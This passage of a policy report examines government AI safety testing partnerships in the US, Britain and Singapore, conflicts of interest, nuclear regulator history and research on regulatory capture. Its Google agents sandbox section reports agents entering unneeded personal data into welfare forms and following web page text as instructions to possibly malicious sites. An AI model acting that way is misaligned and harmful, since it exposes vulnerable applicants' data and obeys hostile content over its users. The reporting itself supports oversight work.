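Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials had by then asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. This explanation has some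 merit, because the June order divided the work on frontier models among several departments.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer connection to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but because the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did.

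The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, which he had announced on 4 October, and had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership". The statement did not explain why the centre had stopped publishing or who could change its conclusions.

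These changes show how a partnership can fail even if companies do their part. Anthropic and OpenAI could supply every model on time, and the public would still gain little if the centre lost its experts or if officials withheld its results from people who could use them. A future administration could also rebuild the centre quickly, since no law specifies how it works with developers.

### How Britain's access compares

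Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary cooperation, but it has far more money than the US centre and a better publication record. It reported how often OpenAI's two newest models broke into its simulated network, but it has been less open about its work on the company's biological safeguards. It could say how serious the safeguards' weaknesses were, and whether OpenAI had fixed them all, without publishing anything an attacker could copy.

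Britain's access can also depend on US government decisions, as it did while the Trump administration was asking developers to withhold unreleased models. The June order could make such influence routine, because it invites developers to choose their trusted partners together with the US government. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

### Singapore's two agreements

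Singapore signed an MOU with Microsoft on 12 June 2026, the day Anthropic's models went offline. Under it, IMDA and Microsoft will develop ways to test AI models, including how safely they work in different languages, and share information about good practice and governance. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that the two would "explore ways" to get access to frontier models for testing, a much weaker commitment than a promise to hand over a model before release.

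Microsoft is an unusual choice of partner because it isn't one of the leading developers of frontier models. IMDA pointed out that the company has its own models and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. That could help Singapore test several companies' products in one place. But Microsoft can't share another company's unreleased model, so Singapore would still have to go to the developer for early access.

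Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, signed an MOU with Anthropic on 14 October. It covers technical exchanges to evaluate Anthropic's models, along with help in building skills and promoting responsible adoption. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund is also an investor in Anthropic, and government engineers use the company's products. But *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) quotes Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, as saying that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. He added that organisations in Singapore could apply to the company's cyberverification programme, like organisations anywhere else.

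Singapore can still learn a lot from a released model. It can check whether safeguards work in Malay or Tamil, and exchanges with Anthropic's engineers may help it design better tests. But by the time its testers find a serious fault, the model may already be widely used. Early access would let Singapore ask for a fix before launch and warn its banks and hospitals about new abilities before attackers had them.

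### Why some governments get more than others

The American government has the strongest position because the leading Western developers are based in the United States and want its business. It can restrict exports of a model, as it did with Fable, and it decides which outsiders get classified information about threats. Its agreements don't contain these powers, but every company negotiating with it knows about them.

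Britain has less power over American companies and partly compensates with expertise. A developer that submits a model to AISI gets skilled attackers who privately report what they find, which would be expensive to buy. This gives companies a reason to keep submitting models, but it wasn't enough to protect Britain's access when the US government objected.

Singapore is a small market even though its people use AI heavily. Koh reports that Singapore ranks second among 121 countries for use of Anthropic's Claude relative to population, at nearly six times what its size would predict. Its population of about six million therefore uses Claude roughly as much as 35 million people would at the average rate. Singapore could restrict a model at home, but its companies and government engineers would lose a tool they rely on, while Anthropic would lose only a small part of its sales. The EU has a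 far larger market and binding law, so a developer has much more to lose by refusing its requests.

A small country can improve its position by joining with other countries or by offering developers something they lack, such as tests in languages they know poorly. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has called for an independent global body to govern AI. One of his senior ministers, K. Shanmugam, wants frontier developers to share information about AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would do so as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

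## When the government is also investor, customer and promoter

Anthropic and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced their MOU on 14 October 2026 at the opening of the company's Singapore office. By then the Singaporean state had several other interests in Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, owned shares in the company, government engineers wrote software with its products, and the ministry wanted more Singaporean firms to adopt AI. If the government's testers find a serious fault in an Anthropic model, disclosing it could lower the value of the shares, disrupt the engineers' work and embarrass the ministry.

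### Singapore's stakes in Anthropic

Koh reported that GIC first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round, and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. GIC contributed only part of each sum. Investors valued Anthropic at US$380 billion in the February round and US$965 billion in the next one, according to Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore*, so GIC's shares more than doubled in value within months. By October the company was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of up to US$2 trillion, and a damaging test result shortly before the listing could have cost GIC a lot of money.

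GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and ministers sit on its board. According to the finance ministry, the government sets GIC's overall risk limit but plays no part in individual investments, which GIC's managers choose. This separation stops the digital ministry from telling GIC to buy Anthropic shares, but officials can still learn from newspaper reports that GIC owns them. Singaporeans also benefit when GIC does well, because the government can spend up to half of the reserves' expected long-term returns.

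More than 1,500 GovTech officers use Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and edits software, to help build and maintain public digital services. As a customer, GovTech has good reason to want strict tests. If Claude Code put a security hole into a website that handles tax records, GovTech would want to find it before a hacker did. But the more its engineers rely on the tool, the harder it would be for GovTech to act on a finding that they should stop using it.

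The ministry's interest as a promoter is the easiest to see. Its top civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, said at the opening that the partnership reflected a commitment to "scaling up the responsible adoption of AI". Anthropic was advertising 12 jobs in Singapore that day, in areas including sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reported that the company had no plans for a research operation there for the time being. The researchers who know most about its models' faults will therefore mostly be elsewhere. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no sum of money or headcount, and that the numbers it did include came from Anthropic.

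GIC's shares and GovTech's use of Claude are not evidence that the tests were biased, and nobody has shown that they changed any result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is government-funded but works from Nanyang Technological University, and its researchers gain nothing personally if GIC makes a profit. These overlapping interests do make silence harder to interpret. If Singapore tested Claude and published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether the model had done well, the testers were keeping an unfixed weakness secret, or somebody wanted to avoid bad news before the listing.

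### IMDA's two tasks

IMDA both promotes and regulates businesses. It helps digital companies grow, and it also licenses telecoms firms and broadcasters. As Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, it can fine companies that fail to protect personal data.

The two tasks could conflict in the testing sandbox. Suppose a tester finds that a shop's chatbot will reveal other customers' addresses. The part of IMDA that runs the sandbox wants companies to look for such faults without fear, while the part that enforces the data law might want to investigate. IMDA avoids this conflict by not asking for results. Companies must report serious data breaches, but a leak that a tester finds before anyone exploits it may not count as one, so the customers might never hear of it.

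IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) shows the agency promoting AI and governing it in the same announcement. The release, issued jointly with the organisers of a technology conference on 20 May, announced a new Nvidia research laboratory and a commitment of more than S$300 million from OpenAI. It also announced an update to Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, with contributions from more than 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and Google. OpenAI's money came with an MOU with MDDI that covers applied AI, training and wider access to AI but does not include safety testing among its three pillars.

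The same release describes a testbed in the Punggol Digital District where companies will try out delivery, cleaning and security robots among the public. IMDA is one of the organisers, and the companies will operate under an exemption from the Active Mobility Act, which governs the use of public paths. Singapore keeps the two tasks somewhat separate here, because the exemption involves the Land Transport Authority, which has less reason than IMDA to want a successful robot industry. No comparable second agency has to agree to IMDA's voluntary AI guidance.

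### The companies that Temasek owns

Singapore's other large state investor, Temasek, owns companies that sell AI services. One is Aicadium, which TechNode Global describes as Temasek's centre of excellence for AI. In 2023, Aicadium joined the AI Verify Foundation as a voting member and published a discussion paper on generative AI with IMDA. The paper identified six risks and suggested policy ideas, including disclosure standards and a way to divide responsibility among the companies involved in an AI product.

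Aicadium planned to develop test labs, so it stood to gain if policy increased demand for testing. The state, as its ultimate owner, also stood to gain. The paper may still have given good advice, and readers could see both IMDA's and Aicadium's names on it. But a private competitor might wonder whether IMDA would have given it the same opportunity.

A newer example is Temus, a firm that Temasek established to help organisations adopt AI. According to IMDA's May release, Temus will hire 50 specialists for an "AI Foundry" with support from Digital Industry Singapore, a joint office of IMDA and two other economic agencies. IMDA is therefore helping a state-linked company put AI into banks and hospitals while also writing the guidance on how those organisations should test it.

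### The Google agents sandbox

In August 2025, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore began testing "computer use" agents with Google. These AI agents operate a web browser much as a person does. Google offered government agencies early access to such a tool from its Project Mariner, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event*. The agencies contributed realistic public-sector tasks. *AI Agents* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency's summary of the joint findings, says that the sandbox lasted about four months and covered three kinds of work.

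In the simplest case, an agent checked government websites, measuring how quickly pages loaded and whether search boxes worked. It also found the faults that testers had planted, such as dead pages and filler text.

The agents also tested chatbots for safety by entering prompts in several languages and formats. They entered the prompts with close to full accuracy, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks*. This saves staff typing, but judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe is a separate and harder job. Early on, the model's default filters interrupted the work by blocking harmful prompts that safety testers need to send.

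The riskiest task was helping people apply for social assistance. The agent guided users through the application and asked for missing details, such as financial information. When testers gave it personal information that the form did not require, it entered some of it anyway in a significant number of cases, only occasionally asking a person first. It also sometimes mistook text on a web page for instructions and went to other, potentially malicious sites. These faults matter more than they would in a shopping assistant because people who need financial help can't choose a different government to apply to.

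Google helped test its own technology and write up the results. This had clear advantages, since the agencies could study an agent early with help from people who knew how it worked, and the joint paper disclosed faults that reflected poorly on Google. However, the agencies' summary is milder than the press account. It warns about privacy breaches in general terms but omits the agent's tendency to enter unneeded personal details. It gives no error rates and describes the safety-testing method only as "not entirely error free".

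A vendor can also influence the lessons people draw from a fair test. The summary recommends dividing responsibility for security among the platform, the organisation that uses the agent and the end user. This is sensible because each controls different things, but it also limits what Google would have to answer for. The summary names Google's Agent2Agent protocol as an example of the common standards that agents will need. It does not compare Google's agent with a competitor's, so an agency choosing a supplier would have to run another test.

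MDDI and Google announced a wider partnership on the day the findings came out. MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026) describes work on health research, teacher training and multilingual safety benchmarks, and more Google engineers to help local companies adopt agents. Google's head in Singapore called the partnership "a scalable blueprint" for the world. IMDA's release gave Google further good publicity by recommending the sandbox paper to other governments that want to use agents.

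The government decided to give officials other Google agents before it had the sandbox's findings. In August 2025, while the sandbox was still being prepared, GovTech announced that selected officers would get Google Agentspace, a platform for building and running agents, according to GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI*. Agentspace is a different product, and administrators could restrict its access, so the decision may have been safe. But the government was already Google's customer for agents when it helped to judge them.

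### The same pattern elsewhere

Britain's technology department houses AISI and also promotes the use of AI. In July 2025 it signed an MOU with OpenAI under which the two would look for ways to use the company's models in public services, and OpenAI would explore investing in British infrastructure and share more technical information with AISI. AISI still published alarming results about the hacking abilities of two OpenAI models, although a company may not object to findings that its models are unusually capable.

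On 6 August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would offer them ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. The US testing centre had examined ChatGPT Agent only weeks earlier. At that price, the main benefit to OpenAI was that officials would become familiar with the product, since they may keep it when the price goes up. The testers and the buyers worked in different parts of the government, but both belonged to an administration that wanted American AI to succeed.

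A government's role as customer can also hurt a company, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. If a company depends on government contracts, officials can pressure it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic has made similar agreements elsewhere. Its MOU with South Korea's science ministry covers AI in the public sector as well as safety testing and cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic eyes South Korea growth ahead of IPO with Seoul office*. Marketing-Interactive reported that in Australia the company agreed to work on safety research while it explored investing in data centres. A government that wants both investment and safety information from a company has to consider whether it will lose one by pressing for the other.

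### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has combined promotion and safety before, in nuclear power, where mistakes could be catastrophic. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the private nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

The commission's task of promoting nuclear power affected what the public learned. In 1957 it published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its experts updated the study for larger reactors and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the update, and the papers became public only in 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled much of the safety research, and its head prioritized a future type of reactor over safety tests for the type power companies were buying.

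Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reactor development to a separate energy agency. The NRC had no reactor programme to defend, and it got its own research office, so its staff did not have to ask reactor developers to pay for tests that might embarrass them.

The split did not fix everything. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. Both the manufacturer and the NRC had information about that incident, but nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, which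 had inherited its regulatory staff from its predecessor.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs there. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the regulators and TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to act. The commission blamed the 2011 disaster at the plant on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

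Japan then created a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry, with more independence and with restrictions on staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first time it had refused a restart under the rules Japan introduced after the disaster, and it is good evidence that the regulator was willing to cost the industry money.

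But Japan already had a second safety body outside the economy ministry before the disaster, the Nuclear Safety Commission. In the early 1990s one of its working groups asked power companies to draft the reasons why plants did not need to prepare for a long power cut. The group was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but it still depended on the companies' expertise. The new authority also relies on information from the companies. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have used unrepresentative earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant.

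The two histories support separating the people who judge safety from those who promote the industry, especially in decisions about what to research and publish. They also suggest that separation achieves less if the new body keeps the old staff or can't check what companies tell it. Singapore's AI testers would have that last problem in any ministry, because Anthropic would still decide which unreleased models they see.

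The comparison is limited because the nuclear regulators could refuse a licence, whereas Singapore's testers cannot stop Anthropic from selling a model. The nuclear industry therefore had a great deal to gain from influencing its regulators. The testers' main power is to publish their findings, so control over publication is the most important thing to protect from the government's other interests.

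### Why a small state might combine the roles

Singapore has a limited number of AI specialists. If it split them among a promoter, a regulator and a testing body that rarely spoke to each other, each might know too little to do its job. For example, an engineer who has watched an AI agent put unnecessary personal details into a welfare form has learned something useful about how to test the next agent.

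Ministers make this argument openly. Josephine Teo has said that the risks of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood" and that the government needs to learn from its partners' experience (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). She wants the government to be "a leader and not a laggard" in using agents, and has compared the Google sandbox to trying one's own dog food (Teo, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*). *Learning through usage, Singapore seeks AI, quantum computing edge* (Chng, 2026) describes this as a general policy of deploying new technology early to learn from it.

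The sandbox supports Teo's case, because the trial revealed practical faults that officials would have been unlikely to find by reading a vendor's documents. The approach is riskier when the government learns from a service that people already depend on. Teo has warned that citizens may act on wrong information about their health or benefits.

There is less evidence that combining roles gives Singapore influence over developers. GIC helped to finance Anthropic, yet Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models. Google gave the agencies early access to its agent, but for a project about using it in public services. Singapore may therefore have gained more access as a customer and showcase than as an investor. Publishing bad results makes a showcase less useful to a vendor, which gives the vendor a reason to be more careful about what it shares next time.

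Singapore's financial regulator is a better argument for combining roles. The Monetary Authority of Singapore supervises banks and is also responsible for developing the country as a financial centre. In May 2016, after three inspections, it ordered the Swiss-owned BSI Bank to close its Singapore business for serious breaches of money-laundering rules, and publicly explained why. The closure hurt the country's private-banking reputation in the short run, but a financial centre also needs customers to trust its banks. An agency can be strict with an industry it promotes when the agency takes a long view and has the power to act. The Monetary Authority could inspect BSI's records and shut the business down, but Singapore's AI testers have no such powers over Anthropic.

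## Evidence that industry influence displaces the public interest

Singapore Airlines helped develop a way to check an AI assistant's facts, which benefited the airline and everyone else who could then use the method. Another company might use the same kind of access to keep an awkward test out of a guide. Both cases would look much the same to outsiders, who would see officials consult a company and then publish something it liked. To tell useful advice from capture, outsiders need to know what the policy should have been and whether the company caused it to turn out differently.

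### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known explanation of why an industry might want to be regulated. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". An industry can profit from the government's power to force people to do things in four ways: through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on new competitors over subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. His examples included the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

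Voters put up with rules that favor industry because each voter loses only a little and has hardly any reason to study them, while a company may gain millions. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that companies can also reward politicians with donations and jobs.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways lost the most business to trucks on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, and the data matched. But Carrigan and Coglianese describe political scientist Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation. Thinly populated states tend to have long rail journeys, and a heavy truck endangers fewer people there, so a state that cared only about safety might have chosen the same limits.

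Later events also went against Stigler's claim that regulation serves industry "as a rule". In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the rules that had kept new firms out of air travel and trucking, and adopted consumer and environmental rules that industry had opposed. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, later called Stigler's picture of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative", according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

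### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough for others to challenge
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- that the industry meant to bring this about, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

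People often skip the third step. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have often cited this letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested lawyer expected.

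The fact that a company benefited from a rule is not enough to show that industry influence displaced the public interest. Almost any rule helps some people at the expense of others, so an investigator who looks for winners will nearly always find some.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a policy worse, but the public is still better off than with no policy. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the policy or completely replaced it. By this reasoning, a testing guide that omits an important risk because a company wanted it omitted may still be worth having. They use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced.

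The two editors admit that their test may miss real cases, since companies' efforts to influence officials can be hard to document. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor who appeared with Carpenter on a panel covered by The Regulatory Review, uses a looser definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. This definition is useful as an early warning, but it would also include an agency that repeatedly took good advice from those firms.

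The first step, identifying the public interest, is especially hard for AI testing. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. That approach could work for the EU, which has an AI Act. Singapore's Starter Kits and the American access agreements are voluntary, and no comparable law sets their goals, so critics have to defend their own standard.

### What policy experts said

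*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews about American policy on general-purpose AI. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, a few of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in January or February 2024. The interviewer showed people a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

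| Channel | Interviews that named it | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials in meetings, at dinners and through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence research through money, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold awkward facts and publicise favourable ones |
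| Status | 7 | Use the prestige of their executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for content, co-host events and build ties with journalists |

Donations and gifts came up as important in only four interviews. The interviewees were more worried about influence over what officials think. They said companies run workshops for policymakers on which harms matter and warn that regulation would help China win an AI race. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than officials do.

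That last point applies especially to testing partnerships, because most of their work is technical. Participants in a meeting about how to score a chatbot's answers have little opportunity to ask whether an immigration office should use the chatbot at all.

Companies can also influence research without changing any researcher's mind. They can fund academics who already agree with them, or lend computing power to projects they find useful. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That is good evidence of unequal access, but not of what the lobbyists achieved.

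Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared corrosive capture, which would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the barriers to competition that had worried Stigler. Interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest requires, naming 14 different goals for regulation. Only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

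Interviews suit this subject because so much lobbying happens in private. But the counts show how often people named a channel of influence, not how much it changed policy, and the list the interviewer showed them may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and their results may not apply outside the United States. They also left out the ways in which industry influence might help the public. Their study is good evidence of what informed people worried about in early 2024, before any of the governments they discussed was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

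### What 100 news articles showed

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in the news. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss press reports. From these discussions and earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, the team listed 27 "capture mechanisms", ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what a technology can do.

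The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a set of articles deliberately chosen to be about capture, which researchers had shared in a private forum. To find the other 75, all from Reuters, the team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the EU and the UK around three international summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. It kept Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "summit", judged 181 of them suitable and sampled from those.

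Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped a label if either still found the evidence too thin. For example, one coder thought that the French AI company Mistral was putting economic pressure on the German government by working with a German defence firm. The other disagreed, and the team dropped the label after deciding that only explicit threats should count. This process was careful, but the coders agreed so little at the start that another team could easily get a different total from the same articles.

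The team found 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none. The two most common groups of mechanisms were attempts to influence knowledge and public debate, and what the team calls "elusion of law". The second group includes companies disregarding existing laws (17 per cent of articles) and stretching their meaning (14 per cent). The most common argument in favour of industry was that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent), followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent).

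The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Lobbying could still be common, since a private meeting becomes news only if a reporter hears about it. The ranking therefore reflects news coverage more than how often companies use each tactic.

Many of the 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that trains a model on books without permission may break the law and harm their authors without changing any policy. Even when an article describes lobbying, the total does not show whether the lobbying worked.

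Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is "primarily descriptive and interpretive" and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They also warn that their sample may be biased and that news organisations may themselves be under industry influence. Even so, they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but showing this would require evidence about outcomes, and the articles in their sample mostly provide evidence of attempts at influence.

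Neither study can show what policy would have been without the companies' involvement. To show this, a researcher would need something like drafts from before and after companies commented, or two similar governments, only one of which consulted industry. Neither study covered Singapore.

### What companies send to regulators

Official documents can give researchers slightly more direct evidence about the policy itself. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. They kept 2,664 comments after removing very short ones, mass mailings and unusable files, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

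Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and law than those from businesses. This counts against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. That tactic had come up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. But a company that can meet officials in person has less need to cite evidence in written comments, and the study of these comments does not trace what officials did with them.

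Tran and colleagues review other attempts to trace this, some of which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The study suggests that agencies often mention comments to make their decisions easier to defend in court. The long list of companies that IMDA thanked in its first Starter Kit is therefore weak evidence that each of them changed the kit.

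### Do tests favour the risks that worry buyers?

Critics of the partnerships could argue that companies steer testing towards faults that put off customers and away from harm to everyone else. The strict test can be applied here by assuming that the public interest requires testers to look for serious harm to outsiders, such as job applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects.

Singapore's 2025 pilot is weak evidence that industry influence displaces the public interest. As many products were tested for damage to the company's reputation as for unfair bias, but nobody has shown that an earlier plan gave bias more weight, so there is no evidence that policy changed. Deployers could choose their own risks, but there is no evidence that they lobbied for this, and it may have been IMDA's idea. When IMDA revised its draft Starter Kit, it gave bias more weight by adding it to the main risks.

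The proposed international standard for red teaming is a better example, because it covers only attacks through prompts, a limit influenced by current industry practice. But there is no evidence that a company pushed to leave out other attacks, and the drafters may just have wanted a first standard they could finish.

The critics' best reply is that the evidence may be confidential. The AI Verify Foundation's governing committee normally keeps its proceedings private, so the absence of any record of lobbying there is only weak evidence that none took place. Minutes showing who proposed and opposed each test would help settle the question.

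The criticism is less convincing for tests of the models themselves. The British and American testing centres test whether models can help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, which few ordinary buyers would pay to test for. But one AI ethics researcher who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought that companies draw attention to generated text and images, while uses in policing, surveillance and the military are ignored.

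### Do voluntary schemes delay binding rules?

A company that has already promised to behave well can tell lawmakers that a law is unnecessary. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about promises such as those AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A think-tank executive thought these announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation.

Voluntary commitments may influence a law's content without delaying it. They could even speed it up by giving legislators a text to copy. On the same day in September 2026, President Trump sought a voluntary pact with AI companies and opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made early access compulsory. The timing suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the bill would have passed without the pact. Better evidence would be interviews with the senators who opposed the bill, or a comparison with a similar legislature that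 had no voluntary scheme. The EU has both a voluntary code and binding duties, so one need not replace the other, although in the EU the law came first.

Trump's June 2026 order on early testing comes closer to meeting the strict test, though it concerns the terms of a voluntary scheme rather than a delayed law. The final version shortened the review period after industry representatives objected to the draft, so policy moved towards what companies wanted. The evidence is weakest on the first step, whether the public lost. That depends on whether testers needed the extra time more than defenders needed the new models sooner, and there is little evidence on that.

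### Do large firms gain from the standards they help write?

A fixed cost is easier for a large firm to bear. If a standard requires tests that cost $200,000 per product, testing one product would take 20 per cent of annual sales at a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.02 per cent at a firm with $1 billion. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

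But a good safety standard that no company helped to write would have the same uneven effect. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar argument about American limits on cotton dust in factories. An economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and concluded that they liked the costs the rule would impose on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public supports it.

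*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, especially when a few large firms hold most of the resources and know more than the regulator. This is a good reason for care, but not evidence that any particular standard has helped those firms. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier to entry when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is persuasive for frontier developers, but not for small companies that build products on other people's models. Another interviewee thought that developers had yet to sell their products successfully and so weren't trying to keep out competitors. That argument is much weaker now that Anthropic plans to list on the stock market.

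Singapore's Starter Kits probably do little to keep out small firms for now, because they are voluntary and some of the testing software is free. Specialist testing firms have benefited most clearly so far. Resaro, for example, suggested accreditation and later received it. But accreditation also helps buyers, so this case fails the first step of the test. To show that large firms had gained in ways that harmed the public, a researcher would need compliance costs for firms of different sizes, their market shares before and after, and a record of what each firm had proposed.

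### When industry loses or asks for rules

The AI industry cannot simply buy the policies it wants. Technology companies fought the regulation of general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, but the EU imposed binding duties anyway. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic's newest models off the market, at great cost to the company.

However, a company can lose the main argument and still get an exemption, so a defeat doesn't prove that the public won. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would face the strictest rules.

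Companies sometimes ask for regulation, as Anthropic did when it called for binding rules on all frontier developers. The interviewees disagreed about why. One thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. Another suggested that a large company may support a law when its competitors are doing something unpopular, for example with customers' private data. Both reasons could apply to the same company. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. A company would show its sincerity more reliably if it kept supporting a bill in private after legislators added a clause that costs it money.

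### Governments that wanted adoption anyway

A government may favour industry because it already shares industry's goals. Singapore's ministers want local firms to adopt AI quickly, and the Trump administration wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Both could have reached these views without influence from Google or OpenAI. In eight of the 100 articles they examined, Birhane and colleagues found governments adopting industry's framing of an issue alongside arguments about competitiveness. This shows that officials and companies talked in similar ways, but not which side persuaded the other.

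Carpenter and Moss would count a change in official thinking as capture only if companies had deliberately caused it for their own benefit and it had harmed the public. That is very hard to show when officials and companies wanted the same thing from the start.

Open disagreements, such as those over the June order and Fable, are more informative because they can show who gave way. Singapore has had no comparable public dispute over its testing guidance. Its officials may have yielded to companies in private or never disagreed with them.

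Bringing consumer groups into meetings between companies and officials could help if companies had talked officials out of stricter tests, but it might not change the policy if ministers had put fast adoption first all along.

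## What binding law and better terms can add

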